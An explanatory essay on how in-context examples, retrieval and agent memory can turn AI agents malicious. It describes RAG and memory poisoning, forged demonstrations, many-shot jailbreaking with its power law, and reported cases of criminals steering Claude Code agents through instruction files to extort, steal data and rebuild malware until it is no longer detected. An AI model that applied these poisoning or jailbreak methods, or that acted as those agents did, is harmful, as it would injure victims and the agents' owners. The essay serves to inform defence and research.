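# How in-context learning and retrieval can be used to make AI agents act maliciously

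## How agents learn from examples and retrieved documents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, and reads the result. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to make those predictions, and they normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. An agent's behaviour after release therefore depends heavily on its context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

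An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and chooses its instructions, tools and reference material. Developers constantly turn general models into specialised agents, such as claims handlers or programming assistants, just by choosing what they read. An operator with criminal aims can use the same method to make an agent act maliciously. An outsider who can add text to what someone else's agent reads can sometimes also use it to make the agent act against its owner.

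### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent software assembles a text prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

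The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt has to include whatever information the model will use about the job so far, and the prompt keeps growing. Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that one call can take in and produce. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use up this window. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the software replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there.

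The user's words are a small part of the text an agent reads, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out. Much of the rest comes from the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and from project files, saved memories and "skills", which are short guides the agent opens when it needs them. The proportions vary a lot. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people who build working agents, found that 52% of the agents had system prompts under 500 tokens, while some had more than 10,000.

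When a customer-service agent at an online shop replies to a complaint, its context might contain the customer's message of one or two lines, along with the shop's instructions on tone and refunds, two passages from the returns policy, a record of a similar case from last week and the output of an order lookup.

### Examples in place of training

In-context learning (ICL) is a model's change of behaviour in response to material in its context, with its weights unchanged. Suppose the shop sorts support tickets into two queues, which it happens to call K2 and M7. The codes are private, so no training text explains them. The operator puts four sorted tickets in the context:

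- "You charged me twice in March": K2
- "My parcel never came": M7
- "The refund is £5 short": K2
- "The courier left the box in the rain": M7

The next ticket, "I got someone else's order", has no code after it. A capable model will answer M7. It has inferred from four lines that K2 covers money and M7 covers deliveries, and that the answer should be only a code, though nobody stated either rule. Each pair of ticket and code is called a demonstration, or a shot.

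*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of in-context learning. It introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it "zero-shot", with only an instruction, "one-shot", with a single demonstration, and "few-shot", typically with the 10 to 100 demonstrations that fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2% across the three conditions. The gap between conditions often widened as models got bigger. Many current models accept hundreds of times as much text, so the window no longer limits the number of demonstrations much.

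"Learning" is a slightly loose word for how a model uses examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from those examples or recognises one from its training. Five years later, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms as largely unknown.

The older way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on examples of the task. Brown and colleagues estimated that it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and at the time it usually gave better accuracy. A shop that fine-tuned a model on its tickets would get one that sorts them without examples in its context and keeps doing so until someone retrains it. The model with four examples loses the codes as soon as the examples leave its context, but if the shop renames K2, the operator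 only has to edit a few characters of text.

That convenience seems to be the deciding factor for most teams. Of the 20 agent projects that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews in 2025, 14 used off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning. Teams said that fine-tuning took substantial work and that they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model was updated. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, so 70% is a poor estimate for the whole market, but the same reasons would apply to almost anyone who builds on a model that someone else updates.

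Advice on how many examples to give has changed recently. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* strongly recommended a varied set of typical examples. By July 2026, Anthropic was warning that examples of how to use a tool confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and that a well-designed tool works better. This is an argument for fewer examples, but it also suggests that stronger models still follow the examples they get.

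### Retrieval

A prompt can hold four examples but usually not a company's whole document archive, most of which would be irrelevant to any one question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store of text, the knowledge base, for passages relevant to a query and adds only those to the context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name and a design that later systems have mostly kept.

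Before any query arrives, retrieval software splits the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, a separate and usually smaller model, then turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers. The encoder has been trained to give texts about similar things vectors that point in similar directions. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system scores every passage by how close its vector is to the query's.

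A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a query vector q and a passage vector d it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

where q · d is the dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results) and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The system ranks the passages, keeps the k best, where k is a number the operator picks, and discards the rest. This is top-k retrieval.

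Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a readable meaning, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Say a customer writes "My kettle arrived cracked, can I have a new one?" and the encoder returns (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The shop's knowledge base holds three passages:

| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing damaged goods | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
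| Refunds on unwanted goods | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 0 + 16 + 0 = 16 | 16 / (5 × 5) = 0.64 |
| Removing limescale from a kettle | (12, 0, 9) | 15 | 36 + 0 + 0 = 36 | 36 / (5 × 15) = 0.48 |

With k = 2, the passages on replacements and refunds go into the context and the one on limescale stays out, although it is about kettles. Ranking by the dot product alone would instead put the limescale passage first, because its vector is long. Lewis and colleagues used the plain dot product, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores as standard options. Systems that first scale every vector to length 1 get the same ranking from either score. Both scores measure closeness to the query, which does not depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

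In the last step, the software combines the chosen passages with the question and the operator's instructions, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. Using several passages helps when the top-ranked one is a poor match. In a fact-checking test by Lewis and colleagues, the top passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. The model also drew on what it had learned in training, since on another set of questions it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

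Developers have since refined retrieval. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes hybrid systems that combine vector search with keyword matching, and rerankers, which are models that process the query together with each candidate passage and reorder the list. Agents have also begun to run their own searches. In nine of the 20 projects that Pan and colleagues studied, retrieval was part of the agent's workflow, often as a tool call or a configured step in a longer sequence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, looks through file names and searches for keywords as it works, which Anthropic calls a "just in time" strategy. The retrieved text then arrives as a tool result, but it still ends up in the model's context.

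Retrieval lets developers update the knowledge a model draws on without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 positions, such as the presidency of a country, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They gave one model a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then one from 2018, without changing its weights. When the index matched the year in question, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the indexes were swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Lewis and colleagues count it as an advantage that such an index is plain text, which people can read and write to. An outsider who can write to the index can also change the model's answers without retraining it.

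### Memory

Agent memory consists of records that an agent saves from past work and retrieves in later sessions. It combines the two techniques above, since the agent searches the records as in RAG and uses the results as demonstrations for ICL.

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes episodic, semantic, procedural and working memory, using an example that fits the online shop. Episodic memory holds a record of what happened in each return request the agent handles. After hundreds of requests, the agent may derive a general rule, such as that goods reported damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement, and this rule is semantic memory. Procedural memory holds scripts for processing a return. Working memory is whatever is in the context for the current case, including anything the agent has retrieved from the other stores.

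Episodic memory has the closest tie to in-context learning. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which each record pairs a past task with what the agent did about it. When a new task comes in, the system finds the K records with the most similar tasks, often by cosine similarity, and puts them in the context as worked examples. The agent then tends to imitate them. Xiong and colleagues measured this in three agents: one that queries hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that classifies network attacks. The more closely the new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the new output resembled the old output. They call this the experience-following property and observed it with several underlying models.

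Imitating past attempts helps an agent when those attempts were good. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested agents that save their own successful attempts on practice tasks and retrieve from them at each decision. Success rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, from 55% to 64% on the game Wordcraft, and from 75% to 79% on a database benchmark. The gain on ALFWorld was larger than the gain from replacing the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, with the stronger GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and a current one would start from a higher success rate. The agents improved with use without any change to their weights, which is a large part of why developers want agents to have memory.

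Agents can become less accurate if they save every run to memory. The hospital-records agent in Xiong and colleagues' study answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 good records. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it added every run, right or wrong, and rose to 38.9% when it added only correct runs. That filter compared each run with a known right answer, which a deployed agent would not have. When a language model judged the runs instead, accuracy was 31.4%.

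Distilling episodes into rules can hurt performance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents free to keep their raw episodes did better than agents that had to keep merging them into summaries, though raw histories grow without limit and eventually have to be compressed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs that also store failures, with notes on what went wrong. Users of Claude Code once pressed a key to store a note, but according to Anthropic the agent now saves what seems relevant on its own.

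### One text from many sources

Instructions, requests, passages, memories and tool results have different authors and deserve different degrees of trust, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the context window as a "shared space" in which the software combines the operator's commands with untrusted outside data.

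Developers label the parts of a prompt by role. Bolin explains that each item in the opening list of the Codex prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), similarly assigns levels of authority, and instructions from a higher level override those from a lower one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this "chain of command" as the model's guide when instructions from different sources conflict. But roles are coarse labels, and Codex puts its own description of the user's computer under "user", although the user never typed it.

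The labels are also more text for the model to interpret. Databases can separate data from commands more strictly, because a programmer can pass input in a form that the database will never run as a command, whatever the input contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no such boundary, because internally they don't distinguish data from instructions and there is "only ever 'next token'".

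A model has to work out which instructions to follow even when there is no attacker. Anthropic found in records of its own staff's work that a single request to Claude Code could contain conflicting instructions about comments and documentation, because the system prompt, the skills and the user disagreed. The model could generally tell what the user wanted, but it had to think harder to do so. It faces the same kind of problem when it sees both an order from the shop's owner and a sentence in a retrieved document that only reads like an order. It has to use labels, position and wording to decide which to obey.

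## What it means to train an agent for malicious purposes without changing its weights

Training a model normally means changing its weights. People also use the word more loosely for shaping an agent through what it reads while its weights stay the same, much as a company trains a new employee with a handbook and a folder of old cases. In this looser sense, someone trains an agent for malicious purposes when they put material in its context, or in a store it reads from, to make the agent harm somebody.

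This description covers both a gang that writes a fraud handbook for its own agent and a gang that slips a false page into the handbook a bank's agent uses. The two gangs need different access and have different victims, and different people can stop them. The simplest way to tell such cases apart is to ask who supplies the material and whose interests the agent then harms.

### Who supplies the material

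An operator controls nearly everything an agent reads, including the system prompt, the knowledge base and the saved memories. When the operator is a criminal, the agent does what its owner wants and harms other people. The model may refuse harmful requests, and the company that hosts it may notice the activity and close the account. An operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers faces only the refusals.

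Some users try to get a model or agent to break rules that someone else has set, which is known as jailbreaking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group that told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a security expert and used a made-up scenario to get help finding flaws in real devices. Other users fill a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying with forbidden requests. Jailbreaking usually harms third parties, but it can also harm the operator, as when a customer talks an online shop's agent into a refund.

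An outsider, who neither sets up the agent nor takes part in the conversation, can only write something where the agent might read it, such as a web page, an email or a file in a shared code project. The harm then falls on the agent's owner or its users. In programming, outsiders can also use the files that an operator relies on to guide an agent. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) warns that attackers exploit files that coding agents trust.

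| Role | What they control | Who suffers | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, tools, knowledge base, memory | People outside the operation | The model's refusals and the host's monitoring |
| User | Their own messages and uploads | Third parties, sometimes the operator | The model's refusals and the operator's safeguards |
| Outsider | Some text the agent may read | The agent's owner or users | The text has to reach the agent and change what it does |

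One person can fill several of these roles. A criminal who runs a programming agent on a hosted model is the agent's operator and also a user of the hosting company's service, who has to get around that company's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group, labelled GTG-50020, that was both an operator and an outsider. It ran its own attack agents, and it also injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing environment, which then exposed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to several companies' models. The group later used the stolen keys to power further attacks.

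### Four kinds of material

Suppose someone wants the shop's agent to pay refunds that nobody is owed. They could instruct it to approve a request, or they could give it false information, such as a forged policy page that gives customers a year to return goods. In the second case, the agent would still be trying to apply the shop's policy, but it would apply the wrong one.

Attackers could also supply demonstrations, such as a few invented records of past cases that each end in a refund without any checks. These records work without any explicit order or policy, through in-context learning and the tendency of agents with memory to copy what they did in similar cases.

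Expert knowledge is different because it can be entirely true. A guide to the weaknesses of payment systems makes an agent better at a job it already has, without misleading it or giving it a new aim. This mostly matters when the operator is the criminal. An outsider seldom has a use for it, since making someone else's agent more competent doesn't turn it against its owner.

The four kinds call for different checks. A filter that looks for commands may catch planted instructions, but a forged policy contains no command, so someone would have to compare it with the real policy. Each invented refund record may look ordinary by itself, and expert knowledge would pass a fact-check.

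Real material often mixes these kinds. A criminal's instruction file might contain orders, a false account of why the work is legitimate and a good deal of sound technical advice. A library of solved cases provides both demonstrations and expertise. It still matters which part changes the agent's behaviour, because a defence against one part may not work against the others.

### Fine-tuning, poisoned training data and misinformation

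Fine-tuning can also make a model serve criminal ends, but it changes the weights, so its effect outlasts any one context. Supplied text has a lasting effect only if it stays in a store the agent retrieves from or leads the agent to save new memories. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights or a company that will train the model on the customer's examples. An operator can equip an agent through its context with just a text file, and can reuse that file with a different model.

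Training-data poisoning means planting text where a developer will collect it to train a future model. It resembles the outsider's method, and the literature calls both "poisoning", but they take effect at different times. Poisoned training data has to survive collection and filtering and then change the weights, which may take months, while a planted document works as soon as an agent retrieves it. The same web page could do both if an agent reads it this week and a developer copies it into a training set next year.

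Ordinary misinformation is false text aimed at people. An agent might find a bogus health claim online and repeat it, even though nobody wrote the claim with agents in mind. The writer's purpose distinguishes such misinformation from an attack on the agent. This distinction matters little in practice to someone protecting the agent, since the false page has the same effect either way, but it does matter for counting attacks. A study that treated every false web page as an attack would greatly overcount them.

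### Two hard cases

Suppose the shop's agent also pays suppliers. An outsider alters a supplier's bank details in a document that the agent retrieves, and the agent pays the next invoice into the outsider's account. The agent looked up the account and paid the bill, just as its owner asked. One could object that nobody has trained it for anything, since its aims and habits are the same as before and only one fact is different.

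The definition above locates the malice in the person who supplies the material, so the diverted payment counts. A clerk's typing error that misdirected the money would not count, even though the agent would behave identically. The objection would succeed if "malicious" described the agent, but that reading would also exclude some of the clearest criminal cases, because operators lie to their own agents about what the work is for. Monitoring the agent's reasoning for bad intentions would therefore reveal none in the case of the diverted payment.

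The security manual is accurate, and its readers include people who protect computer systems and need to know how attackers break in. An agent testing its owner's network uses the same passages as one robbing a stranger. By the definition, the manual becomes part of malicious training only when somebody supplies it for a harmful purpose. An investigator can't determine that purpose from the text alone, and would learn more from whose systems the agent accesses and whether their owners agreed.

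Even that evidence can be unclear. Anthropic reports that one attacker in its 2026 cases claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic now sends higher-risk dual-use requests through a verification programme for people who do defensive work, but a person who downloads a model and a manual goes through no such check.

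### The "AI Agent Traps" framework

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, SSRN, 2026) is the best-known attempt to classify the outsider's methods. It defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. Like the definition above, this one depends on purpose, so it excludes ordinary misinformation.

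They sort traps by the part of the agent's operation that each one targets:

- Content injection traps target perception, for example with commands that software reads but people can't see on the page.
- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, through slanted or authoritative wording.
- Cognitive state traps target memory and learning.
- Behavioural control traps target action, with explicit commands.
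- Systemic traps target the way many agents interact.
- Human-in-the-loop traps target the person who supervises the agent.

Cognitive state traps are the closest match to in-context learning and retrieval, and they come in three classes. In *RAG knowledge poisoning*, the attacker puts fabricated statements, such as the forged returns policy, into a store that the agent searches, so that the agent treats them as verified fact. *Latent memory poisoning* puts harmless-looking data into the agent's memory, where it has no effect until the agent retrieves it in a particular later situation. *Contextual learning traps*, such as the invented refund records, steer in-context learning towards the attacker's goal by corrupting the demonstrations an agent learns from or the feedback it gets on its performance.

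Two of these classes each correspond to a kind of material, false facts in one and demonstrations in the other. Latent memory poisoning is defined by where the material is planted and the delay before it takes effect, so a planted memory could hold a false fact, a demonstration, or an instruction for later. Planted instructions in general fall mostly under content injection and behavioural control. Franklin and colleagues accept that an attack can belong to more than one category, and describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical than the others.

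The framework also shows that the list of four kinds is incomplete. A page can bias an agent's summary by describing a product in glowing, official-sounding language, without giving an order or stating anything false. Such slanted text is most like false facts, since it distorts the information the agent works from, but fact-checking would not remove it.

The framework leaves out the operator. It covers traps placed in the environment to catch other people's agents, so it has no category for a criminal who deliberately fills an agent's knowledge base, and it doesn't address expert knowledge. Evidence about operators comes mainly from companies that have caught people misusing their models.

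### What criminal operators have supplied

The most detailed early case is an extortion campaign that Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* disclosed in August 2025. One criminal using Claude Code potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent helped break into networks, copied sensitive records, analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

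The criminal had written an instruction file that Claude Code read as background to every interaction. It set out preferred methods and priorities, and gave a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The file therefore combined instructions and expert knowledge with a false fact.

How much this file achieved is unclear. Anthropic says it let the agent standardise its attacks while still adapting to each victim. But the same report calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and says that Claude Code made tactical and strategic decisions itself, including how to get into networks and what to steal. Both statements can be true, since the file could have made the campaign consistent while the model supplied most of the competence.

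Later operators relied more heavily on files to direct their agents. Anthropic's 2026 report describes GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents did much of the work, from phishing to data theft, and when security products detected the group's malware, the agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operator intervened mainly to edit the skill files that directed this work. CyberInsider, reporting on Google's threat tracker of September 2026, describes a similar criminal operation in which agents used playbooks in text files to manage scans and deal with errors. The attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours, and it stole thousands of credentials. Google's researchers said the techniques were old but the speed and independence were new.

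Standing files have uses outside hacking too. In covert influence campaigns, Anthropic found files of political doctrine that the operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, along with lists of banned words and shared files of approved sources. These files kept the content consistent, so people producing it for the same campaign didn't need to coordinate or even know one another. Most of the content still drew little or no genuine engagement.

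Some operators have supplied knowledge on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers were experimenting with a plugin for Claude Code that contains a condensed library of more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. According to Google, loading the model with these cases "facilitates in-context learning" and steers it to analyse code like a seasoned expert, so that it finds logic flaws it might otherwise miss. This explanation is plausible, and it is the clearest published link between in-context learning and criminal use. However, Google reported only experimentation and doesn't attribute a particular break-in to the plugin. The library is also a dual-use manual, since a company could use it to find flaws in its own code.

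Another group built its own knowledge base for its agents. Anthropic traced the group's espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. Their agents looked for flaws in network security products around the clock and used the knowledge base, which grew over time, to help form hypotheses. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the manufacturer) in one month. The operation targeted roughly fifty organisations, and in one break-in it took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company.

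The same group kept its campaigns going by saving target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions in memory, so that every session could start with what earlier ones had accumulated. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw a suspected China-linked actor use an agent with a memory system to attack a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The memory system kept a lasting record of the targets' exposed systems, which let the agent switch between tools based on its own reasoning. CyberInsider mentions an exposed criminal server whose directories held knowledge and memory files for a reconnaissance agent. The criminal platform later organised and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

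These reports show that criminal operators in several countries give their agents instructions, knowledge and memory for several kinds of crime. We can't tell from them how common the practice is, because they cover only operators who got caught, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases over typical ones.

### How much supplied knowledge adds

A case report also cannot show what an agent would have done without the material. Anthropic tries to judge "uplift", but it uses the term to mean the difference between an attacker with AI and one without. To measure how much supplied knowledge contributes, researchers need to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without that knowledge.

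Fang, Bindu and colleagues ran such a comparison in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), using 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some systems haven't yet fixed. An agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public advisory for each flaw and one (7%) when it didn't.

This is a very large effect for a few paragraphs of public text, but advisories are an unusual kind of knowledge because they identify a particular flaw in a particular system, which saves the agent from searching for it. A general manual of security techniques doesn't do this, so it is unlikely to raise success by anything close to 80 points. In the same study, GPT-3.5 and the open models tested exploited none of the flaws even with the advisories, so the advisories helped only a model that was already capable enough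 to use them.

General experience has produced smaller gains, at least on harmless tasks. The stores of past successes that Sarukkai and colleagues tested raised success rates by at most 16 percentage points, though on household tasks in a text game that was a bigger gain than upgrading to a stronger model. If something similar holds for crime, a good store of past successes could partly make up for a weaker model. It may not, because breaking into computer systems is so different from doing household chores in a text game. But it would matter if it did, because criminals can't always get the best models. Every malicious cyber operation in Anthropic's 2026 report ran on the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none on the more capable Fable or Mythos.

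Guru and colleagues scored the risk posed by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score combined the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The actors' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). This fits the idea that the model now provides much of the expertise an attacker used to need, which would leave less for a library to add.

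They expect the dividing line in future to be scaffolding, the code and tools built around a model so that it can carry out a long operation by itself. Their main example is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although its range of techniques was comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in how it connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and had it chain the stages of an attack together. Instruction files and memory can be part of such scaffolding, but the scores don't separate their effect from that of the tools. The scores are also Anthropic's own judgements about accounts it selected because it had enough detail on them.

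All this supports a serious objection to worrying about supplied knowledge, that stronger models need less of it. A current model's training data includes a great deal about security and may already cover old vulnerability cases. Anthropic's advice to give its newest models fewer examples also supports this objection.

Events in 2026 strengthen the objection. In September, CyberInsider reported that Google had not seen attackers fully automate the process from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting it. Two months later, Google announced a case. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for security fixes in widely used software, works out what flaw each one fixed, then writes and runs an attack. Data on its server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

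Yet this system also depends on text its models didn't get from training. Every security fix contains new information about a specific flaw, and the models have to read the fix to use it, much as GPT-4 had to read the advisories in 2024. Better models can evidently work from a less explicit hint, since a fix doesn't explain the flaw the way an advisory does. But training before release can't cover a fix that came out last week, a victim's network layout, or a password that another agent stole yesterday.

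So the objection seems right about general expertise but wrong about specifics. A library of cases from 2010 to 2016 will probably add less to each new generation of models, while fresh advisories, private research and records of the current campaign should remain useful. Stronger models may even benefit more from such material, as GPT-4 did where weaker models didn't benefit at all. But they don't always succeed. Otto notes that after two flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

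## Why examples in the context can override safety training

A library of old cases can make an agent better at breaking into computers, but it helps a criminal little if the model refuses. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the training rewards the better ones. Demonstrations in the context can weaken the model's tendency to refuse, because it picks up a pattern of compliance from them much as it picks up which tickets go to which queue. When the context shows an assistant answering one harmful request after another, the model becomes more likely to answer the next.

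### From five examples to hundreds

Researchers had already tried to override safety training with a handful of demonstrations in the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested hundreds, which had only just become possible because the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested its attack mainly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, using requests for violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. Five demonstrations had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

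Another evaluation used yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits such as psychopathy. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make every model tested give the malevolent answers. The models were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, from four companies. Answering a personality questionnaire harms nobody, so this result is better evidence of how general the effect was than of how dangerous it was.

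The attack needed access to a model's programming interface (API), where a customer can submit a whole conversation, including turns that never took place. Consumer apps such as ChatGPT didn't allow that. A criminal who builds an agent on a hosted model normally has API access, so this requirement was little obstacle. Someone attacking another person's agent would have to get the examples into something the agent reads, such as its saved memories.

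### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect grew along a predictable curve. With n demonstrations in the context,

expected negative log-probability = C·n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side is the negative natural logarithm of the harmful response's probability, averaged over many requests. It is 0 when the response is certain and rises as the response becomes less likely. C sets the height of the curve, and when K is 0 it equals the value with one demonstration. The exponent α (alpha) sets how fast the value falls as n grows. K is the floor that the value approaches as the prompt includes more demonstrations.

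Suppose that K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 4. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real model. The value is then 4/√n, and the probability is e raised to minus that value. The last two columns repeat the calculation with C = 8.

| Demonstrations | Value, C = 4 | Probability, C = 4 | Value, C = 8 | Probability, C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
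| 64 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 88% | 0.25 | 78% |

Doubling C makes the harmful response look almost impossible with one demonstration, but the attacker can restore any given probability with four times as many demonstrations. Reaching 37% now takes 64 demonstrations instead of 16, and reaching 78% takes 1,024 instead of 256. In general, doubling C multiplies the number needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5.

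Lowering α would help the defender far more. With C still at 4 but α at 0.1, the attacker would need 4^10 demonstrations, about a million, to reach a probability of 37%. Raising the floor K to 3 would also work, since it would keep the probability below 5% for any number of demonstrations.

The percentages are a simplification, because the law applies to the probability of a particular response, and any specific long answer is improbable even when the model is certain to comply in some wording. The percentages are easiest to interpret literally for the yes-or-no questions, where the response is a single word.

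### Why training only delayed the effect

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several stages of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised C, but neither lowered α. They then trained models on attack prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations, either supplying harmless responses or rewarding them. This also raised C but barely changed α.

In the table, this is the change from C = 4 to C = 8. A developer who tests the trained model with few or no demonstrations sees a large improvement, but an attacker with enough room in the context window can still reach the old success rate by adding more demonstrations. Needing more demonstrations might be enough protection if the window is short, but it protects less as windows get longer.

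The researchers also plotted curves for harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, and found power laws there too. They took this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers might struggle to prevent the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from context. The evidence is indirect, because quite different processes can produce power laws.

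Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the demonstrations, so they had a higher α, which suggested the problem would get worse as models grew. But the comparison held the training method roughly constant, and training methods have changed a lot since.

### Defences built for demonstrations

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reported that fine-tuning could flatten the curve after all. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks ending in a proper response. They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the host strips out the special markers that separate speakers' turns, so that invented turns no longer look real.

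The largest change came on a test in which the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting its user. After 48 demonstrations, the original model gave an acceptable answer 3% or 4% of the time, depending on which of two AI judges scored the answers, while the fine-tuned model gave one 97% or 100% of the time. On three of the four test sets, the fine-tuned model's curve stopped falling. Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the earlier study failed because their training data included attacks adapted to get past the sanitisation.

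The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless number pattern from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than the original model. But when AI judges compared the two models' replies in long everyday chats, they preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%.

Llama's window held only 8,192 tokens, which is small by current standards. On the one test set where the curve kept falling, the researchers projected that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations if the window were four times as long. So α is less fixed than it seemed in 2024, but testing a defence in a short window can't establish that it holds in a long one.

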